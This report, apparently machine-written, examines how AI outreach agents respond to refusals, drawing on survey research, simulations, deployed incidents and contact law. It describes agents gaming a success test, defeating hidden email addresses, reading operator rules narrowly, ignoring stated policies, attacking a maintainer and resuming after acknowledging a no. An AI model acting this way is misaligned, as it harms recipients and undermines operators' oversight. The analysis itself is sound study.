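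Language models make it easy to write a follow-up message that answers a person's stated objection, but this approach has a poor record in surveys. Calderwood and colleagues tested a leaflet that addressed common reasons for refusing, and it had no effect. In a study cited by Dutwin and colleagues, letters tailored to people's concerns did worse than a general appeal to their sense of community. Another study found that interviewers who listened to a recording of the first refusal before calling back did no better, and possibly worse. Experienced interviewers seem to succeed partly by adapting to what people tell them, but they do this during a live conversation.

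### Price, quality and later drop-out

The cost of a converted interview, meaning one with someone who first refused, depends on how the survey reaches people. In the Millennium Cohort Study, where interviewers visit homes, a converted interview cost more than three times as much as an ordinary one. In a large American telephone survey, it cost only about a third as much as an ordinary one, because getting an ordinary interview by dialling random numbers wastes many calls on lines that don't lead to a household. An outreach agent is closer to the telephone survey, since it already has a working address and another email costs almost nothing.

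People who refuse a first request and agree to a second often do less of what they agreed to. Calderwood and colleagues found that 72% of converted families completed every part of the survey, compared with 87% of families who had agreed at once. Dutwin and colleagues report that converted respondents skip more questions, though three studies that checked answers against records found that their answers were no less accurate. The nearest equivalent in outreach might be a speaker who gives a good talk but won't send slides or stay for the panel.

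Whether converts remain in a survey depends heavily on what they agreed to. In the British panel, Burton and colleagues found that 82% of those who gave a full interview after refusing gave another the next year. Only 35% of those who had settled for a telephone interview, or whose relatives had answered for them, gave a full interview the next year. In most years, the panel kept more than 95% of all the people it had interviewed the year before. A smaller request may get more people to say yes, but a smaller share of them will go on to give a full interview.

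The randomised comparison doesn't support the conclusion these figures suggest, that conversion keeps people in a study. In 2012, 62% of the families that Calderwood and colleagues had converted took part again, against 26% of those who had refused twice. But among all the families assigned to a second approach, 34.0% took part in 2012, about the same as the 33.6% of comparable families whom nobody had approached again in 2008. Many converts would probably have come back anyway. A conference organiser who accepts a researcher's refusal this year and sends a new invitation next year may likewise lose less than they fear, provided the researcher hasn't asked them to stop writing.

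### Whether people mind the second request

The same comparison provides some evidence about harm. If the second approach had badly annoyed many families, fewer of them should have taken part in 2012, and there was no sign of this. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with a difference of up to about five percentage points in either direction. This evidence is limited because the hard refusers had already been set aside, the families had four years to forget the visit, and people can resent a request without leaving a study they otherwise value.

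Stoop and colleagues, whose book draws on the European Social Survey, argue more directly that refusal conversion is not unethical. As Voorpostel summarises their case, refusers generally don't feel harassed by a second request, and many then cooperate. Their cooperation is weak support for the argument, because some people agree the second time only to avoid the discomfort of refusing again. Whether refusers feel harassed is more relevant, but the claim is only about what is generally true. It would still hold if one refuser in twenty felt harassed, and if an agent followed up with 10,000 refusers at that rate, 500 people would feel harassed.

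Conversion rates don't measure how people who refused twice felt. In 2005, the Swiss panel recontacted 794 households. By the end of the year, 159 had completed the household questionnaire and 526 were still counted as refusals. Some of the 526 may have been indifferent to the extra call and others furious. Researchers would have to contact them again to find out, and the most annoyed would be the least likely to answer.

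Dutwin and colleagues advise against repeated conversion attempts. They know of no evidence on how well a third request works, and they worry about respondents' rights and the profession's reputation. The problem is harder for panels because every new round brings another request. Of the 6,177 households that the Swiss panel put through refusal conversion, 42% went through it more than once, and 58 households did so at least seven times. Some had taken part in between, so these figures aren't simply counts of ignored refusals. Since 2008, when a household refuses outright, the panel has left it alone for the following year before trying again.

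The case for refusal conversion in surveys doesn't automatically apply to sales. Survey researchers approach refusers again partly for the sake of everyone who relies on the results, and no substitute can fully replace a person selected for the sample. A company that follows up on a declined sales pitch mostly benefits itself, and it can usually find another customer. Even in surveys, the benefit can be modest. Calderwood and colleagues found signs that conversion had reduced bias in only two of the seven family characteristics they examined, voting and housing tenure.

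A survey call may annoy people about as much as a sales call because, as Dutwin and colleagues point out, they may not distinguish the two. But survey refusers have protections that sales prospects often lack, such as ethics review and trained staff who decide which refusers not to contact again. Even if a second request from a university causes little resentment under those conditions, one from a company's AI agent could cause much more.

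## What AI outreach agents do after a refusal

Survey organisations keep records on people who refuse, but nobody seems to keep equivalent records for AI agents. The evidence on what agents do after a refusal comes from simulations, in which researchers control what the other side says, and from incidents that annoyed enough people to be reported in the press.

### Customers who can always change their minds

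In *SmartSalesBench*, Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore had language models try to sell Samsung phones to reluctant customers, who were also played by language models. Each of the twelve customers had a budget, a main fear and a reason for resisting. Ravi, for example, was afraid of wasting money, and Karthik preferred OnePlus phones. The team varied the maximum number of turns in a conversation. In one version, if the customer's interest stayed low, a store manager with a larger discount and a more urgent manner could take over from the fifth turn onward.

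| Limit on the conversation | Purchases, average of four models | Purchases, Llama 3.1 8B | Average turns, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 16.1% | 10.1% | 3.9 |
| 10 turns | 44.4% | 24.2% | 8.4 |
| 10 turns, manager may take over | 43.6% | 25.4% | 8.4 |
| 20 turns | 42.6% | 22.9% | 8.3 |

Raising the limit from five turns to ten nearly tripled sales, but every customer's script names something that will start to win them over, such as an instalment plan within Ravi's budget or a comparison of the two phones' software for Karthik. More turns give the agent more chances to find it. In the decision model, *p*, the probability that a refusal is soft, is close to 1 for all twelve customers, so the agent should nearly always carry on. The result is weaker support for persistence with real people, some of whom won't change their minds, such as researchers who will never speak at a small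 conference, whatever the organiser offers.

The simulation software ends the session when a customer uses certain "hard-no" phrases, so the agent never has to decide whether to stop. The software also counts some ambiguous answers as purchases. It detects purchases partly by looking for 18 phrases, including "theek hai", Hindi for "all right", which a customer could say to accept an offer or to end a tiresome conversation.

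With Llama 3.1 8B, conversations were on average no longer under the 20-turn limit than under the 10-turn one. The agents hardly used the extra turns, so the drop from 44.4% to 42.6% doesn't show that persistence stops working after ten turns. The manager's takeover is more informative because it made almost no difference to sales, even though the scoring didn't penalize the added pressure. Interest levelled off after about the third turn among customers who didn't buy but kept rising among eventual buyers, and an agent could use this difference to stop sooner.

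The main score is the share of sessions that end in a purchase. An agent that pesters a customer for ten turns and fails scores the same as one that accepts the first no, so *H*, the harm from a wrong follow-up, is effectively zero under this score. Teja and colleagues logged a "Sales Pressure Index" for every session but left the results for a future paper.

A sale that counts as a success may not be good for the customer. One customer, Rahul, can spend at most 15,000 rupees, but the cheapest phone costs 17,999, and only the store manager can discount it enough to fit his budget. None of the five least successful pairings of salesperson and customer involved Rahul, and the best of those five ended in a sale 21.7% of the time. If that ranking covers every pairing, each salesperson sold Rahul a phone in more than a fifth of their sessions with him. Unless he traded in an old phone, four of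 the five salespeople could do this only by exceeding his budget.

The results are also weak evidence about current agents. The four models are small, open ones from 2024. One of them, Phi-3.5-mini, made a sale in 72.6% of the ten-turn sessions, which Teja and colleagues consider unrealistic. Without it, the average falls from 44.4% to 35%. Three of the team's annotators checked 50 transcripts for realism, but no real shopper took part. The preprint is more useful as a warning about training, because an agent that learned from these customers would learn to treat a refusal as a sign that it had not yet found the right argument.

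### A patient who isn't in the mood

In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, to play a robot that persuades an elderly patient to go to physiotherapy. The patient gave the same four replies in the same order in each of 14 conversations, and the agent was free to respond. The agent's instructions varied between conversations. For instance, they might give it an assertive personality or tell it the patient's age.

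| Patient's reply | Agent kept asking, persuading or proposing a session | Agent let it go or offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not in the mood for physiotherapy" | 14 | 0 |
| "No, I am still not up for physiotherapy" | 10 | 4 |
| Pain in the knee | 11 | 3 |
| Feels like flu | 0 | 14 |

The agent always accepted a refusal when the patient gave flu as the reason, but usually didn't when the patient was reluctant. After the second no, it asked for the patient's reasons in eight conversations and strongly recommended going in four, and in two of these it did both. Asking "What's holding you back?" invites an objection that the agent can then try to remove, unlike a clarifying question, which a plain "no" fully answers.

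If agents generally accept "I can't" and argue with "I don't want to", people will have a reason to invent excuses. The women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups recommended saying they were ill even when they weren't. Likewise, a researcher might write "hectic this quarter" because telling earlier agents she wasn't interested had only brought more questions. That would make her replies even harder to interpret.

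The flu reply always came fourth, after three other attempts to get out of the session, so the agent may have been responding to the number of refusals as well as to the illness. Vonschallen and colleagues also analysed only one conversation for each set of instructions. They later generated five of the scenarios 100 times with each of three models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the wording fairly similar but did not compare how often the agent gave up.

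Vonschallen and colleagues think the agent sometimes gave up too early. In their earlier research, physiotherapists and caregivers said that such an agent should try three times before stopping, and shouldn't try to persuade a patient when the session could do harm. Three attempts make sense for a patient who will benefit from the session and lives among staff who know her. This norm does little to justify an organiser writing three times to a stranger, because the organiser gets most of the benefit.

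The agent also suggested, in its answers about the knee, that physiotherapy, perhaps with adjustments, might relieve the pain, although its instructions contained nothing to support this for this patient. An outreach agent could similarly answer "hectic this quarter" by assuring the researcher that the talk will take hardly any preparation. That would sound helpful, but the organiser might later have to explain why it was false.

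In a second study, 27 Swiss adults rated some of the agent's messages. They found the agent more persuasive when its instructions made it assertive and expressive. They were asked whether it would have convinced them, but not whether they would have felt pressured, so a developer could not tell from these ratings when the agent had gone too far.

### Many agents, one inbox

Most incidents outside the laboratory begin before any refusal, when agents write to people who never asked to hear from them. In September 2026, agents on the iLands platform emailed journalists, lawyers and academics to offer small paid services. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes offers to fact-check an article for $20 and to explain what an AI agent is for a fee. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, counted about 40 such emails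 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all mentioned his research, and most asked for money in some form. He later put the number at more than 50 in one week, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which relays reporting by *Nature*.

Sebo didn't answer. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the same *Nature* report, there were too many emails and he didn't know how to respond to them. Someone who can send a short no to one odd request may not answer any of fifty, so the more agents write to a person, the less each one learns about what that person wants.

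Mint reports that iLands displayed more than 81,000 active agents in late September. If one in 1,600 had emailed Sebo once that week, he would have received about 50 emails without a single follow-up. DB Pro, which makes database software, published a pitch from an iLands agent that ended "No obligation, no follow-up spam." DB Pro couldn't fault the agent's choice of target, and the agent may well have meant to keep its promise, but the promise doesn't bind any other iLands agent.

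Unlike separate organisations writing to the same person, these agents all use one platform, which could stop the duplication by sharing refusals between them. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that neither the platform nor any human had directed the emails. She added an unsubscribe option and said the company was still reviewing duplicate contact by different agents, sending limits and "stop-contact controls". Koebler confirmed that recipients could now unsubscribe from a single email or from everything iLands agents send.

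An unsubscribe link removes some of the ambiguity in refusals. A person who clicks on "all iLands emails" makes clear that she is refusing and how much she is refusing, without having to write to anyone. Someone who instead replies "not for me at the moment, thanks" has also refused, but her reply protects her from further contact only if the agent understands it and the platform passes it on. Stop-contact controls were still under review, so it would have been unwise to assume that a refusal sent to one agent would reach the others.

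The platform's economics discourage restraint, because agents go dormant without tokens and a new pitch is one way to get more. The founder estimated in Inc. Russia that users still buy about 80% of the tokens, so sales keep few agents running. According to Mint, the company says it has spam filters and platform rules. Whatever the rules were in early September, one man still received 40 emails.

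### From "mostly silence" to "Stop."

AI Village, whose Christmas email angered Rob Pike, provides a fuller record because it publishes what its agents do. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that one of the agents messaged her to ask for a chat that day about the group's story event. When she hadn't replied after 17 minutes, which the agents described as a reasonable wait, they considered sending her an "urgent follow-up". They had also listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", which filled her with dread. Having only one candidate raises *B*, the value lost by a wrong stop, but 17 minutes of silence is no evidence of whether she was interested.

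In December 2025, the team asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a Claude-written summary that may contain errors, describes how the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. After a day they had a few replies and "mostly silence", which they took as a good sign. They kept careful records to prove that each email had gone out, and by Christmas Day they were claiming 157 acts, having in effect replaced the team's test with one they could pass without any replies. The summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

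Some of the developers had hidden their email addresses on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claude Opus 4.5 found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change revealed them, and Willison established from the project's logs that it used this trick to get Pike's address. One reason people hide an address is to avoid mail from strangers. The agent treated the hidden address as a technical problem and doesn't seem to have considered that it might be a mild refusal made in advance.

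Two recipients then objected clearly. Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the matter. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop."

The agents did stop, but the two complaints may not have been the reason. One agent remarked that the complaints "absolutely validate" co-creator Adam Binksmith's new policy against unsolicited email, which suggests that the agents read them after he announced it. AI Digest's timeline puts the discovery of the complaints earlier, at 18:10 on Christmas Day. That can't be right for van Rossum's reply if the timeline uses the same clock as the logs, because the agents didn't write to him until 18:28. So the episode shows that the agents obeyed their operator, but not whether they would have ended the campaign because a recipient asked.

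The agents also interpreted the new rule narrowly. With email forbidden, they started preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and Binksmith had to forbid unsolicited code and comments on GitHub too. A human assistant might have made the same mistake, since the rule mentioned only email. A do-not-contact list that contains only email addresses has the same weakness, because an agent could obey it and still approach the same researcher on LinkedIn. The list should name people and cover every channel unless the person has said otherwise.

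The team has since taken most of these decisions away from the agents. According to the AI Village FAQ, an agent that wants to contact a real person must submit the recipient's name and the message to the team, which approves it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. The team added this step because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. In the decision model, this amounts to treating the agents' estimates of the benefits to recipients as too biased to use, and having a person who gains nothing from the message make those estimates instead.

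Human approval suits an experiment with fewer than two dozen agents better than a platform with 81,000. It may also fail to cover follow-ups to ambiguous refusals, because agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first. If the researcher answers an approved invitation with "hectic this quarter", it isn't clear whether the agent's next message is a reply to someone who wrote in or a new approach that needs its own approval. A sender who copies this system should state that approval of one message doesn't cover a second one after a refusal.

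### ColonistOne and the people who told it to stop

The clearest case of a deployed agent receiving refusals is ColonistOne, which runs on a Claude model. Its developer, Jack Parnell, asked it in February 2026 to market a social network for AI agents. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* reports that the agent sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September, nearly all of them to researchers. Each email described a problem from the agent's own work and asked whether the researcher's field had already solved it. About 60 people (2.8%) replied. Some engaged with the question, some were angry, and some told the agent not to email again.

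ColonistOne says that it hasn't written again to people who told it they didn't want its letters. If so, it handled clear refusals correctly without an unsubscribe link or a human reviewer. The claim rests on the agent's own word. Its detailed session logs disappear after 30 days, and it relies on about 460 notes that it has written for itself. It told the interviewer that if it lost these notes, it would repeat old mistakes and forget promises. This is another reason to keep refusals on a separate do-not-contact list.

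One professor wrote to Parnell about the agent's emails instead of replying to the agent, ColonistOne, which then emailed the professor to criticise this "escalation strategy". This incident comes closest to a misread ambiguous refusal. A complaint to the operator isn't literally a request for no more messages, and the professor may have wanted only to discuss the project. But someone who contacts the operator about how much an agent emails is very unlikely to want another email from it. ColonistOne treated the complaint as a procedural mistake. A sensible rule would be that once a recipient has turned to a human, the agent doesn't write to the recipient again unless the human tells it to.

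ColonistOne had also drawn a broader lesson from an earlier refusal, at least in its stated policy. In *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, Easton posted the agent's account of pitching a story to *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a newsletter for software engineers. The newsletter's bot replied that no human would read the email and that it had blocked the agent's entire domain. ColonistOne dropped five more pitches it was about to send, including four follow-ups, and announced that from then on it would use email only to answer people who had written first.

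The post was online by 5 June, yet the agent kept emailing strangers until September. The same post listed the places where unsolicited email still worked, with universities at the top because most of them don't filter out text written by AI. The agent could argue that the resolution applied to marketing and that its letters to researchers sold nothing, and it may have chosen researchers purely for their expertise. Even so, the post treats the newsletter's refusal mainly as information about filters. It describes in detail how the bot detected the email and how much of the domain it blocked, but includes very little about why an editor might not want such emails at all.

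That distinction affects what an agent learns from a refusal. If it concludes that the editor doesn't want AI-written pitches, it has some reason to expect the same of other editors, and perhaps of busy academics, whereas an agent that concludes only that one route is closed will look for another. Either way, the agent might never write to that newsletter again, so an operator who checked only for repeat messages wouldn't see the difference.

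### When the agent understands and carries on

In autumn 2026, another agent, Velvet Vale, introduced itself as an AI to the roughly 7,500 members of the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list. Heute's *KI sorgt für Aufruhr bei 7.500 Forschern* reports that dozens of members objected to it using their messages as data. The association expelled it about an hour after it introduced itself and banned AI agents from the list. The association controlled who could post, so the agent had no chance to misinterpret this refusal. An individual researcher can block a sender's address, but that protects her less if the agent has several addresses or the platform has thousands of agents.

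The agent's creator, Kevin Quinn, had built it for company and hardly noticed its emails. His case is a problem for the suggestion that an agent should take its doubts to the user before it bothers the recipient. A user who isn't watching may leave the agent's question unanswered as easily as a refusal, so the agent needs a rule for that situation. Stopping is safer, since nobody on the sender's side has judged a second message worthwhile.

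Two further cases show that an agent can understand a refusal and still respond badly to it. After a maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent attacked him. Another agent, Grok Bot, acknowledged a no from its own user and then resumed the next morning. Even a perfect ability to tell firm refusals from soft ones would not have helped in either case, because the first agent knew its work had been rejected and the second had said it understood.

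The deployed cases support firm limits on what an agent may do after a clear no, but they provide much less evidence about unclear refusals, because in nearly all of them people either said nothing or refused plainly. The scarcity of ambiguous replies in these cases is weak evidence that agents read such replies well, since misreadings would rarely become news.

Better evidence may already exist in the transcripts that AI Village is offering researchers, which cover more than a year of its agents' work and include their reasoning and messages. Researchers could identify every ambiguous refusal the agents received, record whether they stopped, asked for clarification or tried again, and compare this with what they wrote about the reply at the time. The approval system would limit what the later transcripts can show, but in the earlier ones the agents decided for themselves whether to write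 again.

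## Legal exposure when contact continues

To decide whether a second message broke the law, courts and regulators look at the channel, the purpose of the message and the words the recipient used. Whether she privately meant her no to be final rarely matters. A mistaken follow-up that costs the sender nothing by email can cost $500 or more by telephone.

### Calls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act

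In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires consent for most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Act imposes strict liability, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine explained in *David Carl v. First National Bank of Omaha* (2021), so a caller has to pay even for an innocent violation. The person called can recover $500 per violation, or their actual loss if that is larger. A judge may triple the award if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly.

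In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An outreach agent that phones people in a synthetic voice therefore usually needs consent before its first call. The Code of Federal Regulations' *47 CFR 64.1200* (2025) requires written consent for advertising calls to homes. It allows up to three non-commercial calls to a residential line in 30 days without consent, if the caller honours requests to stop. The rules are stricter for calls to mobile phones, which most people now use.

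Separate do-not-call rules cover sales calls whether the voice is human or artificial. A seller generally may not call numbers on the national registry without permission or an existing relationship. It must also keep its own list of people who have asked it to stop, and each request lasts five years. According to the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco, the court in *Thompson v. Genesco* held that a person can't sue over a company's own list without first asking to be put on it.

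One call after a refusal may not be enough for the recipient to sue under these rules. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois quotes the provision that lets individuals sue, which applies to someone who has received "more than one telephone call within any 12-month period" from the same entity in breach of the rules. If a human salesperson lawfully calls an unregistered number, hears "take me off your list" and calls once more, only the second call breaks the rules, so the recipient probably can't sue. If the number was on the registry all along, both calls may count. Under the artificial-voice provision, a single call is enough.

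A company that calls a registered number by mistake has a defence if it keeps proper procedures and can show that it really made a mistake. New Penn Financial, a mortgage lender, got a man's number from a vendor and assumed that the customer had agreed to its calls. In *Mattson v. New Penn Financial, LLC*, Hernández (2020) declined to rule for the company before trial because it had never checked whether it was among the lenders the customer had supposedly agreed to hear from. A user whose agent guessed that a refusal was soft and never checked might have similar trouble proving good faith.

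### "Not interested" in court

Judges in California and Oregon have held that telling a caller you aren't interested doesn't oblige the company to stop calling. In the California case, *Jermaine Stewart v. Network Capital Funding Corporation* (FindLaw, 2021), a representative called Stewart to offer a free mortgage quote. Stewart said he didn't have a house, and the representative apologised and ended the call. Stewart later argued that his answer was a request for no more calls. The judge found that it expressed disinterest at best, without "clearly express[ing]" a wish not to receive further calls, so Stewart had no standing to sue.

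The judge relied on a 2019 Oregon case in which a man told Quicken Loans he was "not interested" and said the calls continued. He lost for the same reason. Both rulings distinguish not wanting an offer from not wanting to be contacted. Someone without a house has no use for a mortgage quote today but might want one next year. In the National Law Review's *Bright line*, a lawyer comments, with some irony, that Stewart may have enjoyed receiving occasional offers, but warns that other courts might disagree and that calling him again would be bad for the brand.

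A federal judge in Florida refused to decide without a trial whether a woman's early refusals had asked Quicken to stop calling. She had asked the company about a mortgage in December 2012, then learned that it had no local office and spent several days turning its callers away. She told them "I just don't want to deal with you at all right now" and "I'm just not interested", and that she didn't want to waste their time or have them waste hers. On the fifth day she said "stop calling me". The judge treated only that last call as unambiguous. He concluded that a reasonable jury could take the earlier remarks either as a request to end the calls or as a preference for another lender.

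Quicken's own records made the case harder for it, because on the first day an employee had answered "NO" to "Contact in future?". The woman argued that this proved she had refused further calls. The judge considered it relevant but not conclusive, since the employee might only have thought she was unlikely to borrow. An outreach agent writes far more about its reasoning than a call-centre employee does. If its log contains "probably a firm no, but worth one more try", a recipient's lawyer would want to show it to a jury.

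These decisions differ on how much a judge should settle without a jury, but they don't flatly contradict one another, because the Florida customer refused many times and in stronger words than Stewart did. A decent argument for the stricter Californian standard is that a company that may owe $1,500 a call deserves fair notice. But people who refuse politely avoid the words it requires. The women in Kitzinger and Frith's focus groups thought a blunt no would sound rude, and a householder who agrees with them gets less legal protection than one who shouts "take me off your list".

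"Things are hectic this quarter" would almost certainly not be clear enough to pass the Californian test. Survey researchers often stop contacting someone after an unclear refusal, but these courts let a seller continue until the person refuses clearly.

The FCC has since taken a broader approach to automated calls and texts. Under its 2024 order, a sender must treat a text reply as withdrawing consent if a reasonable person would understand it that way, even if it contains no standard word such as "stop". "Please leave me alone" should pass that test, but "not interested" is arguable. However, district courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the statute, following the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (Kelley Drye, *TCPA Tracker*, 2025).

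Even a clear refusal doesn't guarantee a successful claim. David Carl, who had fallen behind on a credit card, rang a number his lawyers had chosen and said "I really wish you would stop calling." The woman who answered promised to put him on the do-not-call list. She worked for a contractor that handled other customers' debts for the bank. She had no record of Carl's account and didn't pass on his request. The bank called him more than 700 times over the next six months or so, and at least 93 of those calls apparently left an artificial or prerecorded message. The Maine court still ruled for the bank. The case shows how easily a refusal made to one organisation can fail to reach another, though users who run several agents, or hire vendors to run them, can't count on the same ruling.

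### The same "stop" sent by text

American courts disagree about whether the do-not-call rules apply to text messages. A man who had signed up for promotional texts from the department store Kohl's asked in writing three times in 2022 for them to stop, but by his account Kohl's sent at least 74 more. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Wisconsin Federal Court Finds That DNC Provision Extends to Text Messages* (2023) reports that a federal court in Wisconsin let his claim proceed.

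Two courts took the opposite view in 2025. Klein Moynihan Turco's *Major Decision for Defense Bar* describes an Illinois ruling from July, and Burr & Forman's *A Second Florida District Court Holds Texts Don’t Support TCPA DNC Claims* describes a Florida one from October. In the Florida case, Aliana El Sayed answered a promotional text with "stop" and got a message confirming that she would receive no more, but she received two more about two months later. Her refusal was unambiguous, but the court held that a text isn't a "telephone call" and dismissed the claim.

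The statute can be read either way on whether people can sue over unwanted texts. Its definition of "telephone solicitation", in the official text on GovInfo, covers a "telephone call or message", but the provision that lets people sue mentions only calls. Until higher courts settle the question, someone who gets two unwanted texts after saying "stop" might recover up to $1,000 in one district and nothing in another.

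How quickly a company must stop is also open to dispute. Since April 2025, the FCC's rules have given companies at most ten business days to act on a request to stop, down from 30 days. In *Menin v. Star Markets*, described in *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss* (Kershen, 2024), a woman kept getting a supermarket's texts after replying "STOP", and the judge left it to a jury to decide whether the store had acted within a reasonable time. A company whose agent can read and answer a message in seconds will find it hard to explain why it needed the full ten business days to stop.

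### Email in the United States

American law is much more permissive about email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business email strangers without their consent as long as it identifies itself honestly and explains how to opt out. The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days after the message is sent, and the sender must stop within ten business days of a request. The Act covers commercial messages, including a single email from one business to another. The iLands agents' offers of paid services would probably fall under it, while an invitation to speak unpaid at a small conference probably wouldn't.

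Under this law, an agent may follow up on a vague refusal by email. The duty to stop begins when the recipient asks for no more messages, and "hectic this quarter" isn't such a request. Even after a clear request, only federal agencies, state authorities and internet providers can sue under the Act, not the recipient. The maximum civil penalty is large ($53,088 per email at the 2025 rate), but regulators have limited time and are unlikely to pursue one persistent organiser.

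### The right to object in Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to object to direct marketing that uses their personal data. Personal data includes a work email address that contains the person's name. The United Kingdom kept this right after Brexit. Once someone objects, the sender must stop using their data for marketing, however valuable the offer is. The sender must also tell people about the right no later than its first message to them.

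An objection doesn't need to mention Article 21 or follow any set form. The regulation doesn't define how clear it must be, so "I'm not interested, thanks" could qualify more easily than under the American test. "Hectic this quarter" is still doubtful because it concerns timing rather than the use of her data. The right to object is weaker for messages that aren't marketing, because the recipient must give reasons connected with her own situation and the sender can sometimes continue if it has compelling grounds. British regulators interpret marketing broadly enough to include promoting an organisation's aims, so a conference invitation may count.

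The legal problem often starts with the first message. European and British rules each generally require consent before a business sends marketing email to private individuals, with an exception for existing customers. British rules are looser for company addresses. Where consent is required and missing, a clarifying question doesn't fix the problem and may itself count as marketing. The British regulator fined the airline Flybe and the carmaker Honda over such messages.

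Serious breaches of Article 21 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (£17.5 million or 4% in the UK). Recipients aren't entitled to a fixed sum like the American $500. In April 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a German lawyer who kept getting advertising from juris, a legal database company, after he had objected. It held that a claimant must show actual damage, not just a breach, though the damage can be slight and need not be financial. It also held that a company can't escape liability merely by blaming a person under its authority who failed to follow instructions, so blaming an AI agent probably wouldn't work either.

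### British Gas and the letters from a computer

The best-known British case about persistent automated contact is Lisa Ferguson's claim against British Gas, which she left for nPower in May 2006. From August, according to Nearly Legal (2009), she received about six months of bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas, take her to court and report her to credit reference agencies. She wrote and telephoned repeatedly to explain that she owed nothing, but the letters kept coming. *All that gas* (Gold, 2009) notes that she sued under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 and asked for £10,000 for distress and anxiety.

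In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, British Gas tried to have a harassment claim over its letters struck out before trial. It argued that its conduct wasn't serious enough to be harassment, and that the company couldn't be held responsible for it. It also argued that Ferguson should have taken the letters less seriously than letters from a person because a computer had generated them. In Lord Justice Jacob's summary, the company's position was that this treatment was fine "at least if it is all just done by computer". He rejected that position because people program computers and enter the information, and because the company's own system had allowed the letters to go out. The Court of Appeal let the claim go ahead in February 2009.

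The judges decided only that Ferguson had an arguable case, not that British Gas had harassed her. They also did not abolish the rule that some offences require a senior person in the company to have known what was happening. Dyke argues in *Dangerous minds* that this "directing mind" defence survived and that its use depends on the statute.

The answer about automation matters most for outreach agents, because a user who says "the agent sent it, I never saw it" is making British Gas's argument. The Act also covers conduct that the sender ought to have known was harassment, judged by what a reasonable person with the same information would think. If the agent's log contains three requests to stop, the user may struggle to claim ignorance just because nobody read it. No court appears to have tested this with an AI agent, and an agent that acted against clear instructions would raise harder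 questions than British Gas's billing system did.

The case is much less help to someone who received one unwanted follow-up. The Act requires a "course of conduct", which means at least two occasions. An invitation and one follow-up are two messages, but the first was an ordinary invitation. The conduct must also be serious. According to CPAG, a British anti-poverty charity, it has to go beyond "annoyance and irritation" and become oppressive and unacceptable. Ferguson faced months of threats about a debt she didn't owe. A second polite email about a conference is nowhere near that, though twenty after a clear refusal might be.

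The many emails that Jeff Sebo received from iLands agents raise the question of whether each agent counts as a separate sender, which the judges didn't face. If so, perhaps none of them pursued a course of conduct. If a court instead attributed all the messages to the company that ran the system, there would be plenty of occasions, but friendly requests would still have to be serious enough to meet the legal threshold.

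### Ten thousand unclear refusals

Suppose a company's AI agent telephones people in a synthetic voice, with their consent, and 10,000 of them give answers that the agent classes as unclear. It calls each of them once more the following quarter. If 3% of those answers contained words that a court would accept as a clear request to stop, 300 of the second calls are unlawful. The table also shows the results under a looser legal test, which 30% of the answers would meet, and the results if the company's consent forms are invalid.

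| What the court finds | Unlawful calls | Damages at $500 each | Damages at $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% had clearly withdrawn consent | 300 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| 30% had withdrawn consent | 3,000 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Nobody had validly consented | 10,000 | $5 million | $15 million |

Most people will never sue over one call, so the main risk is a class action on behalf of everyone affected. If there is a 5% chance that one succeeds (an invented figure), the expected cost at $500 a call is $7,500 in the first row, $75,000 in the second and $250,000 in the third. That is $0.75, $7.50 or $25 for each of the 10,000 follow-ups. These amounts are the legal part of *H*, the harm from a wrong follow-up, and the first is small enough that many sales teams would accept it.

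The cost per unlawful call can vary widely, as two cases against Dish Network, an American satellite television company, show. Dish paid $210 million to settle a government case after a court found it liable for more than 66 million violations, according to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*. That is about $3 per violation. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Dish Network Hit With Damages of $280 Million and $61 Million* reports that damages in a separate class action came to $61 million for just over 50,000 calls, which is about $1,200 per call. At those rates, the 300 unlawful calls in the example would cost around $950 or $360,000.

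In the class action against Dish, another company had made the calls on Dish's behalf. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note that Dish knew of that company's history of violations, largely ignored complaints and failed to supervise it. A user who hires an outreach service and never looks at the complaints would be taking a similar risk.

The example leaves out the share of people who privately meant a firm no, because a court would judge what they said. The errors that create liability are therefore failures to recognise a plain request. Cutting that error rate from 3% to 0.5% would remove 250 unlawful calls and $125,000 in possible damages. Teaching the agent to guess better what "hectic" means would improve its treatment of recipients but hardly reduce the possible damages. Repeated failures can expose a company to triple damages. In *Rose v. New TSI Holdings*, a man said he had told a company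 at least five times to stop, and Manatt's *Plaintiff’s Cellphone Qualifies as Residential Telephone* reports that the judge allowed his claim for triple damages to proceed.

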